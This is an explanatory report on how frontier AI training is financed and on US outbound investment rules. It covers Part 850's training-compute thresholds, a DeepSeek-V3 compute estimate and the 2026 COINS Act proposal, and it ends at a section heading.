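# Capital and investment screening as levers on frontier AI training

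## Who pays for frontier training and when money becomes the limit

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers measure the effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^25. The chips, buildings and electricity cost so much that developers depend heavily on outside money. That dependence gives governments a possible way to influence AI development, because most states already regulate who may invest in a company, what it must tell its investors and how banks may lend.

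Inbound screening is government review of foreign investment in domestic firms. The US review body is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), led by the Treasury. Outbound screening limits what a country's own citizens and firms may invest in abroad. Since 2 January 2025, the US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program has prohibited some American investments in Chinese technology firms and required notice of others. Governments can also use securities law, bank supervision and the terms of public loans as levers.

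### When capital is the binding constraint

A developer needs chips, power, buildings and the money to pay for them, and whichever runs out first limits its computing capacity. Let B be the money the developer can raise, p the price of a unit of capacity and S the number of units suppliers can deliver. The developer ends up with the smaller of B/p and S. Capital is the binding constraint only when B/p is smaller, meaning that suppliers would deliver more chips and power at the going price but the developer cannot pay for them.

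The industry measures data-centre capacity in electrical power, and a common estimate puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, used that figure in May 2026, investingLive reported, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia has said a gigawatt can cost that much. For example, a developer that could raise $60 billion in a year when suppliers could deliver it only one gigawatt would have $10 billion to spare. A rule that blocked $8 billion of its funding would not reduce the computing capacity it could buy, but one that blocked $20 billion would leave it with $40 billion, enough for 0.8 gigawatts.

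However, other investors may provide replacement money, which is funding from an unrestricted source that fills the gap left by blocked funds. If they provide $12 billion, the developer is back at $52 billion and buys the full gigawatt. The rule's reach, or the share of the developer's funding it removes after counting replacement money, is then $8 billion out of $60 billion, or 13%, and the rule still has no effect on computing capacity.

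When the industry wants more chips than factories can make, the price rises until some buyers drop out, and those with less money drop out early. Limiting one developer's funding during such a shortage leaves more chips for its rivals. If funding is limited for all developers at once, the main effect is a lower chip price, until the cut is deep enough to leave some chips unsold.

### Where the money comes from

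Large technology firms supply most of the money for frontier training from their own operations. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to spend $720–740 billion for the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI models, projected more than $1 trillion for 2027 in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

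Cloud partners own virtually all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI also calculates that the four firms above and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The money behind a laboratory's training is therefore often on another company's balance sheet, and a rule that covers only the laboratory's own shareholders will miss it.

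But much of this investment has little to do with frontier models. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even the five best-resourced developers combined probably used less than half. The rest went to recommendation systems, ordinary cloud customers and smaller AI companies, among others.

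Customer revenue, which investment screening does not cover, has only recently become a serious source of funds. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annual run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a year) rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's securities filing shows revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

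Equity investors buy shares in the developer. Some are venture capital funds, and others are strategic investors with their own commercial interests, such as Google, which backs Anthropic and supplies it with chips. AI CERTs' *AI Compute Financing Hits Wall Street Scale* puts one Anthropic round at $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion. State-owned investment funds, known as sovereign wealth funds, can also join such rounds, so a headline equity figure may include state money.

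Companies also borrow. Established ones can sell bonds on the strength of their own finances, while younger ones rely on private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks. Forkast, a trade publication, counted $71 billion of debt for Anthropic's chip leases within two months. Suppliers often back such loans, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) analyzes a deal that shows how.

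Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments service the debt, and the racks are the collateral. Broadcom, which profits when more TPU systems go into service, guarantees part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion is unguaranteed, is repaid after the rest and pays 8.5%.

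Outside capital also funds data centres. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build sites for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised partial cover if the tenant, the cloud company Fluidstack, stops paying rent. Meta holds 20% of data-centre projects in Texas and at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and will rent the finished buildings.

This source of funding is distinctive because it relies on the supplier's promise. Broadcom provides none of the $30 billion upfront, but its credit allows insurers and pension-style investors to lend at lower rates. Long-term supply contracts are even larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's compute deals at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion as of September 2026. Forkast puts Nvidia's supplier-financed exposure to OpenAI at $600 billion.

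Adding these totals together would be misleading. Customer revenue pays for a lease, and the lease payments repay the loan that bought the chips, so the same dollar of computing can appear in three of the figures. The totals also mix one year's cash with commitments that run for many years.

### What one training run costs

The price of a run follows from its operation count:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) ÷ 3,600 × rental price per chip-hour

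Dividing the number of operations by the speed a chip achieves in practice gives chip-seconds, and dividing that by 3,600 gives chip-hours. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and about half that with the more precise 16-bit numbers. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate is 400 trillion useful operations a second, around 40% of the 16-bit rating.

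A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or roughly 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million. A cluster of 25,000 chips would finish in just under four months. The cost rises in proportion to the rental price and falls in proportion to utilisation, so a 30% price increase would raise it to about $180 million, while doubling utilisation at the original price would cut it to about $70 million.

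Laboratories keep their operation counts secret, so until recently outsiders could only guess where real models fell on this scale. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also reported. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The count includes the later stages of training as well as the initial pass over text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish.

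The statement covers only "most" cases, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that it is compatible with larger totals for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov assumes 3×10^26 for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5×10^27 for a larger successor. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26. The conversion above gives the following rental costs for these counts.

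| Training compute | Example | Chip-hours (millions) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Upper bound for most 2026 Claude models | 69 | $139 million |
| 3×10^26 | Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 208 | $417 million |
| 5×10^26 | Grok 4 | 347 | $694 million |
| 1.5×10^27 | Successor to Fable (Nesov's guess) | 1,042 | $2.1 billion |

When Anthropic backed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which corresponds to a run costing about $14 million, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold would miss some capable models, since many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that regulation should be based on more than the size of single runs.

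### Why levers act on the whole stock of computers

A one-gigawatt data centre costs around 360 times as much as a $140 million training run of 10^26 operations. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, which Josh You at Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or some 900,000 per gigawatt. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second each, a gigawatt of these chips would complete that run in a little over three days.

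Developers want so much computing capacity because they use only a small part of it for the final training of released models. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about as much as Anthropic spends in 31 hours.

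Shares, loans and leases pay for general computing capacity, and the developer decides how to use it. If a financial lever removed a tenth of Anthropic's annual compute budget, the firm would lose about $4 billion, enough for almost 30 such runs. It could still complete its largest planned run by cancelling experiments or serving fewer customers. Serving fewer customers would reduce its revenue, and so its later funding, but only eventually. The lever itself would also take time to work. Lenders in the TPU deal release their money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and a rule that stopped new lending tomorrow would leave every installed rack running.

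Restricting capital may be worthwhile even if it affects research only indirectly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that regulators should pay more attention to limits on research compute, because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under that formula, halving research compute while labour stays constant slows progress by about 27%, and halving progress through compute alone would require a cut of nearly 80%. But AI systems now do part of the labour and run on the same chips, so a cut in compute could also reduce labour. If both halved, the rate of progress would halve. The exponents are assumptions, so these percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a moderate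 cut in funding produces a smaller cut in progress unless it also reduces AI labour.

Cheap training runs also make it harder for governments to stop training by blocking funds. The post by backslashN calls Kaplan's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need less compute than anyone monitors. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and that the strongest models may still need 10^26 operations or more even with this year's better methods. Financial controls have the same problem, since many funds and wealthy individuals can raise $140 million. But that sum would not buy them the knowledge of how to train a frontier model so cheaply, which Anthropic acquired with research computing that costs billions of dollars a year. Capital controls are therefore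 probably more effective at limiting the discovery of efficient methods than at preventing others from copying the result later.

### Money, chips and power in late 2026

Schmidt is the best-known advocate of the view that capital, not energy, is the true limit on AI. He argues that ten gigawatts of capacity, at $50 billion per gigawatt, would take half a trillion dollars, which only a handful of countries or companies could finance. He sees America's deep capital markets as an advantage and thinks Europe cannot raise such sums. The scale is realistic, since OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. But his argument is mainly about who can enter the race, and it leaves open whether the companies already in front are short of funds.

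Some cloud providers describe a shortage of capital too. The Information published sponsored content under the headline claim that capital is the real bottleneck. It was based on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and must borrow heavily to buy them. The panellists were less categorical. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets would always have money for projects backed by customers with strong credit ratings. Charles Fisher of Lambda thought the trouble could be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because data centres take years to build and demand arrives sooner.

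A company may also choose not to commit money that is available to it. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has explained that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different levels of demand one or two years ahead. A developer that places orders based on an optimistic forecast could go bankrupt if demand matches the pessimistic one (24/7 Wall St., 2026). This caution limits spending much as a shortage of funds would, and higher borrowing costs would strengthen it.

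The case that capital is not the limit is more concrete. Campbell Hutcheson, who wrote Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's borrowing, concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate constraint on frontier compute. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its $50 billion building plan, yet investors supplied nearly $50 billion of debt. The strongest evidence is the $4.5 billion lent without a guarantee, because its repayment depends directly on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips. But this is one company's experience, and most of the debt relied on the credit of Broadcom or Google.

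Chip prices and orders also suggest that supply is a tighter limit than money. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, which Josh You attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic buying up capacity. If money had been scarce, owners would have cut prices to rent out idle chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were asking for still more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Venkat Somala traced the 2025 bottleneck in chip production to high-speed memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory.

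Power is harder to separate from the other limits, since a chip is useless without a building with power. Hutcheson considers sites with permits and a large grid connection scarce, and sees Anthropic's use of several developers as a way to get them faster. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan" in the same round of results.

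The leading American developers, then, appear to run short of chips and finished data centres before they run short of money. But their spare cash is shrinking fast. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital investment, fell to $62 billion over twelve months for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Google is one of the guarantors behind Anthropic's data centres, so financial strain at Google would weaken both its own building programme and the loans it guarantees. If a government blocks a few billion dollars from one class of investor today, developers will probably find the money elsewhere. The same restriction could have more effect in a year when the large firms have stopped generating spare cash.

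Continued growth in computing power will eventually strain the supply of capital. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, while OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year. The two leading laboratories can grow faster than the industry only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration by Josh You, they start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, fourfold annual growth would require the world to more than double its AI investment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

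## The 2024 US outbound investment rule and its training-compute thresholds

In August 2023 President Joe Biden declared a national emergency over Chinese progress in technologies with military and surveillance uses, and ordered the Treasury to restrict American investments that might speed it up. The order lists only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a "country of concern." The Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) set out the detailed restrictions, which cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. They took effect on 2 January 2025 as Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs the Outbound Investment Security Program.

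Unlike inbound screening by CFIUS, the outbound programme involves no deal-by-deal review, as the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains. Investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the rule. They may go ahead with a notifiable deal but must report it no later than 30 days after closing. The Treasury acknowledges the report and may ask questions, but it neither approves nor rejects the deal.

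### Whom the rule binds and which companies it covers

Part 850 applies to US persons: American citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone physically in the United States. Someone working in New York for a foreign company is therefore a US person, but employing them does not make the company one.

Americans in senior posts at foreign firms may not direct those firms into deals that would be prohibited for an American. The Treasury Department gives the example of an American officer who sits on a foreign company's investment committee and violates the rule by voting to buy shares in a covered developer of quantum computers. An officer who stays out of the negotiations, the paperwork and the approval does not violate the rule, and the foreign company can then buy the shares with its own money.

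Foreign subsidiaries are not US persons, but the rule reaches their deals through their US parents. A US person is the parent of a foreign entity if it holds more than half of the votes in the entity or on its board, is its general partner, or, where the entity is a fund, is its investment adviser. The parent must report any deal by the subsidiary that would be notifiable if a US person made it, and must take all reasonable steps to prevent any that would be prohibited.

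The recipient of a covered investment is a "covered foreign person", in most cases a "person of a country of concern" that engages in an activity on the Treasury's list. A person of a country of concern can be a Chinese citizen or permanent resident who is not also a US citizen or permanent resident, a company with its headquarters, main business or registration in China, or a Chinese state body. The term also covers a company anywhere in which such persons together hold at least 50% of the votes, the board power or the equity. Moving its head office to Singapore therefore does not by itself exempt a Chinese start-up from the rule. Even a California company can be covered if its founder owns half the shares and is a Chinese citizen without a green card. The Treasury Department considered that case and declined to exempt it.

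The rule can also cover a holding company that does no AI work. The company must hold a stake or board seat in a covered Chinese firm, or have contractual control over it. It must also draw more than half of its revenue or net income from that firm, or incur more than half of its capital or operating expenses through it. Without this provision, a Chinese laboratory could raise American money by placing an offshore parent above the company that trains the models.

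### Which deals count

Buying shares in a covered foreign person is a covered transaction. If the company is unlisted, this applies to a stake of any size. The investor must either file a notice or abandon the deal, even if the investment is passive and brings no control, board seat, special technical information or say in decisions. Convertible debt, which the holder can later exchange for shares, can count twice, at purchase and again at conversion.

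A loan is a covered transaction only if the lender also gets a share of profits, the right to appoint directors or other rights typical of a shareholder. Lenders may accept shares as collateral, but seizing those shares after a default can be a covered transaction.

The rule treats building a new operation in China much like buying an existing one. An American company that acquires or leases land, premises or other assets there enters a covered transaction if it knows or plans that this will create a new covered company or lead an existing Chinese company to take up a listed activity. A joint venture with a Chinese partner, in any country, is also a covered transaction if the investor knows that the venture will engage, or plans to engage, in a listed activity.

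The rule binds an American venture fund directly because the fund is itself a US person. A foreign fund is not a US person, so the rule applies instead to its American limited partners, the investors who contribute money without managing the fund. Their stake is a covered transaction if they know, when they buy it, that the fund will probably invest in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology or AI, and the fund then makes an investment of the kind that Part 850 restricts.

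Contracts for licensing, consulting or procurement fall outside the programme unless the parties use them to evade it. This exclusion and the treatment of loans leave out many of the kinds of financing that pay for computing in the United States. Apollo's funds, for example, bought plain debt to finance chips for Anthropic. Lenders who did the same for a Chinese laboratory could remain outside Part 850 if they took only interest, though export controls might still stop the chips.

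### The exceptions

The exception for publicly traded securities matters most for large sums. A US person may buy any amount of a security that trades on an exchange or over the counter, in any country and any currency. Mutual funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission also qualify. The exception does not apply if the investor receives rights beyond standard minority protections, such as the power to block a sale of the whole company or to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution. Under Part 850, a pension fund could put $1 billion into the listed shares of Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models, without telling the Treasury, while an angel investor putting $100,000 into an unlisted rival would have to report the investment or would be prohibited from making it.

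Limited partners are exempt if they commit no more than $2 million to a fund or obtain a binding promise that the fund will not use their capital for a restricted deal. The Treasury Department had earlier suggested either a $1 million limit or a looser test for passive partners who supplied no more than half of a fund's assets. The $2 million limit applies to each investor, and Part 850 does not cap the number of investors. Seventy Americans could therefore put $140 million into a foreign fund, enough to rent the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations, as long as no US person directed the fund's prohibited investments.

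Other exceptions cover derivatives that give no right to shares, buyouts of every Chinese-held interest in a company, shares that employees receive as pay, and money that investors irrevocably committed to a fund before 2 January 2025. American parent companies may keep supporting restricted work that their foreign subsidiaries began before that date. The Treasury secretary can also exempt a deal in the national interest, after weighing factors such as its effect on supply chains and American technological leadership.

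### What an investor must find out

Most duties under Part 850 apply only if the US person knows the relevant facts. A person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware that it is highly probable or have reason to know it. The Treasury considers what a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned up. It looks at what the investor asked the company, the contractual assurances it obtained or tried to obtain, and its use of public records and commercial databases. It treats evasive answers as a warning sign. An investor who learns after closing that a deal was covered has 30 days to report it.

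Several commenters wanted a published list of covered companies, which would let banks and funds screen deals automatically, as they do for sanctions. The Treasury Department refused because such a list would change often and miss too many companies. Without a list, AI investors may need to know how many operations were used to train a model, a number the laboratory keeps secret. They can demand the number in the investment contract or, if that fails, estimate it from the model's size and training data.

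### The AI tests

The Treasury combined tests of purpose with tests of training compute. Meeting any one of them is enough.

| Feature of the AI system | Notice required | Investment prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Designed to be used for it | Designed exclusively for it, or the company intends that use |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | The company intends that use | No separate prohibition |
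| Training compute, any kind of data | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Training compute, mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^24 operations |

Biological sequence data means records such as DNA and protein sequences. A deal that would otherwise require only notice is prohibited if the Chinese company is on certain government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies.

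The purpose of a young company's AI system is hard to establish. Shops and police forces can both use text mining and image recognition, and commenters worried that any product with such features would count as a surveillance system. The Treasury Department replied that the features are only illustrations, and that investors could judge what a system was designed for from the company's customers, funding, test results and training data. Investors don't need to make that judgment for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, because that threshold applies regardless of purpose.

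A Chinese firm can customise or fine-tune another company's model for its own internal, non-commercial use without triggering the tests, unless the use is military, intelligence, surveillance or one of a few other sensitive kinds. Substantively modifying a model for commercial sale does count as AI development, as does removing a model's safeguards.

### How the Treasury set the numbers, and what they cost

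The Treasury had proposed three possible thresholds for notice, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and three for prohibition, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26. It chose 10^23 for notice and 10^25 for prohibition. Several commenters had asked for 10^26 as the prohibition threshold, to match Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and one pointed out that some widely available commercial models already used 10^25.

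To set the notice threshold, the Treasury Department considered how many publicly known Chinese models each option would cover. It described 10^23 as the lower end of the large models then in existence. To set the prohibition threshold, it also considered expected growth in computing power and the views of government experts. The thresholds therefore partly reflect the market in 2024. The rule directs the Treasury secretary to reassess them periodically but contains no formula for adjusting them as training methods improve.

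At the rental price and chip speed used earlier, a training run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000, one of 10^24 about $1.4 million and one of 10^25 about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford even the most expensive run that stays below the prohibition.

The compute count also applies to each system rather than to a company's whole computing budget. This is a serious gap if the aim is to limit research, because a laboratory could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on experiments, and on many models just below 10^25 operations, without reaching the compute prohibition.

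The rule's treatment of timing leaves another gap. For an ordinary share purchase, the investor has to know whether the company is a covered foreign person at the time of purchase, whereas the provisions on joint ventures and new operations expressly cover plans. A laboratory that has trained only small models could argue that it may freely take American money for its first large run. The wording supports that argument, but it also supports a reply from the Treasury that planning the larger model is already a covered activity, because "develop" includes design research and design concepts.

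One commenter suggested regulating investment in the computing clusters that frontier training requires, identifying them by network speed and theoretical capacity. The Treasury Department said it needed more time and analysis, partly to avoid covering clusters that serve consumers and ordinary businesses, and promised to consider the idea in a later update.

Part 850 does, however, prohibit investment in Chinese companies that develop, install, sell or produce a supercomputer above a threshold of 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, or 100 at 64-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Nvidia rates an H100 at roughly 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 3,000 of them in that space would exceed the 32-bit threshold. If the Treasury treats a dense AI cluster as a supercomputer, investment in a laboratory that installs its own cluster could be prohibited regardless of the size of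 its models. The prohibition would be less likely to apply to a laboratory that rents capacity from a cloud company.

### DeepSeek-V3 under the compute test

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, a week before Part 850 took effect, is a useful test because its developer published the figures that an investor would need. The model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

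6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 operations

DeepSeek's training compute was 33 times the notice threshold and a third of the prohibition threshold. If compute were the only test, an American could have bought shares in DeepSeek after 2 January 2025 but would have had to report the purchase within 30 days. Renting the computing power for a training run of that size would cost about $4.6 million under the same assumptions.

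The investor would have had to know, though, that V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. Someone who multiplied by all 671 billion would get 6×10^25 and wrongly conclude that the deal was prohibited. The formula is also an approximation, and the regulatory definition contains no method for counting later training stages or failed attempts. These details hardly matter for V3, since DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens at the same model size to reach 10^25, but they could determine whether a deal was legal for a model at 9×10^24.

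Regardless of training compute, an investment in DeepSeek would be prohibited if the company intended a model for military use, if the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, or if one of its computer clusters met the supercomputer test. The case is hypothetical, because a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for V3. But it shows that one of the strongest openly available models of its time could be trained with only a third of the operations that would have triggered the Treasury's compute prohibition.

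### Contacts and standing as well as cash

The Treasury Department justified the programme mainly by what it called the intangible benefits of US investment. It argued that US investments are "often more valuable than their capital alone" because they can bring standing, management help, introductions to investors and skilled staff, access to markets and easier access to further finance.

The rule's coverage depends on the help an investor may bring, not on the amount invested. Buyers of listed shares and lenders who want only interest usually bring no introductions or management advice, so the rule exempts them whatever the amount. A venture capitalist with a small stake in a private company may recruit its executives and vouch for it to other investors, so the rule covers even a tiny purchase.

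The Treasury also accepts in its economic analysis that investors from other countries, including countries that are not US allies, may replace Americans in prohibited deals, an effect it calls particularly difficult to quantify. If they replace all the American money, the rule will not reduce the target companies' funding. By the Treasury's reasoning, the rule could still achieve something, because a Chinese state fund might supply the same amount of money without the contacts that American investors provide.

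One item on the list, access to further finance, makes the amount of money matter again. Suppose an American fund would invest $20 million in a laboratory, and its reputation would persuade others to add $80 million. If the fund were blocked, the laboratory could lose up to $100 million, five times the American investment. If Chinese investors supplied the full amount instead, it would lose no money. The Treasury did not estimate where real cases fall between these extremes, and described the programme's security benefits as qualitative.

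The compute thresholds are in some tension with this reasoning. A well-connected investor probably helps a company most in its early years, when it has few customers and little reputation. But such a company is less likely to have trained a model above 10^25 operations, so an investment in it may need only notice, or nothing at all. By the time the compute prohibition applies, the laboratory has shown what it can do and needs fewer introductions. The Treasury can reply that its task was to stop help to the most dangerous systems, and that notification lets it watch the rest. That is a reasonable defence of a narrow security rule, but a rule meant to limit the scale of training would have to consider the amount of money, including large purchases of listed shares and large loans, and the laboratory's total computing capacity.

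The Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector regardless of use, but rejected the idea in 2024 because the cost to American investors and the wider economy would have been significantly greater. Its 2026 proposal, however, would remove the compute thresholds.

### Notifications and the first penalty

The Treasury Department received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The notifications came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs, and concerned both semiconductors and AI. The total does not separate the two, so the number of AI deals is unknown.

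The Treasury Department has received roughly 57 notifications a year under the rule, about 18% of the number it used in its 2024 cost calculation. It had estimated, partly from market data for 2021 to 2023, that Americans would examine 318 potentially covered transactions a year, and it assumed that all of them would be notifiable, which it acknowledged was a theoretical maximum. Some of the gap comes from that assumption, and some may come from investors who avoided China, dropped prohibited deals or failed to report. It is not possible to separate these causes using notifications alone. Notifications also don't measure how much money the rule blocked, because an abandoned deal produces no notification.

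The Treasury Department's *Enforcement* page lists only one enforcement action, over a very small investment. In April 2025, a Chinese fund invested about $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix, a private AI and robotics company. The fund is a subsidiary of Amidi, LLC, an American company that is also the parent of the organisation behind Plug and Play Tech Center, which works with start-ups. The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 for not reporting its subsidiary's investment.

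The Treasury issued the penalty in July 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service, and announced it on 7 October. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reported that officials found the deal through their own market monitoring. The Treasury has not stated which AI test made the deal notifiable. Noematrix's business suggests it was the test for robot control, in which case the first penalty would have had nothing to do with training compute.

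The fine was more than twice Amidi's investment. The maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $368,136 when the Treasury issued the rule, and a January 2025 inflation adjustment raised it to $377,700, according to *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). Twice Amidi's investment would have been about $185,000, so the fixed sum was the maximum, and the fine was a little over half of the 2025 figure. For a $100 million investment, the maximum would be $200 million. Wilful violations can also bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

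A violation does not always lead to a fine. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists factors it considers, such as harm to national security, intent, the seniority of those who knew and whether the investor disclosed the violation voluntarily. The Treasury can also force an investor to undo a prohibited transaction, but not one that required only notice. Because Noematrix's deal required only notice, Part 850 did not oblige it to return the money.

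The Amidi case shows that the Treasury can find a tiny unreported deal made through a Chinese subsidiary. It is weaker evidence about large deals. The Treasury also questioned the American venture firm Benchmark about its stake in the AI start-up Manus, but no investor has yet received a public penalty for a prohibited transaction.

The paperwork may burden small investors more than the threat of a fine. The Treasury Department estimated the total direct cost of compliance at $4.2 million to $9.2 million a year, or about $13,000 to $29,000 for each of the 318 transactions. The cost per transaction would be 14% to 31% of an investment the size of Amidi's, but at most 0.03% of a $100 million investment in a large laboratory.

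## The 2026 proposal to ban US investment in all Chinese AI developers

Biden's outbound programme rested on a presidential order, which any later president could have revoked. Congress gave it a statutory basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which President Donald Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act, which only Congress can repeal, adds a new title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, according to the Treasury Department. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed the regulations the Act calls for. They would replace the AI tests of Part 850 with a ban on American investment in any covered company that develops AI.

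### What Congress decided and what it left to the Treasury

The Act keeps the division between notifiable and prohibited transactions and applies it to five sectors: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems. The last two are new. Congress authorised the Treasury secretary to set the technical parameters of each category, according to the Treasury's press release, which Newsroom America carried as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). The flat ban on AI investment is therefore the Treasury's choice rather than Congress's, and a later secretary could reverse it by writing new regulations.

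The secretary may also add technologies after consulting congressional committees and inviting public comment. The law firm Pillsbury notes that an added technology must "enable military, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities". The Treasury has used this power to propose adding biotechnology.

China is still the country that matters for AI training money, but the Act extends the list of countries of concern to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while Nicolás Maduro's government is in power, Venezuela (Orrick, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments*, 2025). The Treasury's fact sheet states that Venezuela does not currently meet the definition (Stan, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, 2026). Critics cited in Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026) pointed out that American sanctions already cover the added countries,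 which limits the effect of the new restrictions there.

Some provisions help investors. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the Act exempts very small transactions, as defined by the Treasury, and the underwriting of initial public offerings, which Part 850 covers. It also allows the Treasury to publish a database of covered companies and to give investors confidential, non-binding feedback on a planned deal. In 2024 the Treasury refused to publish such a list because it would miss too many companies. The Act addresses that objection by making the database non-exhaustive, so investors still have to investigate companies that aren't listed.

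The Act gave the Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue final regulations. Comments on the proposal are due on 7 December 2026, so officials will have 96 days to read them and finish the text. Until then Part 850 stays in force, and the new rules will not apply to earlier deals, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*.

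### How the proposal would change the rule

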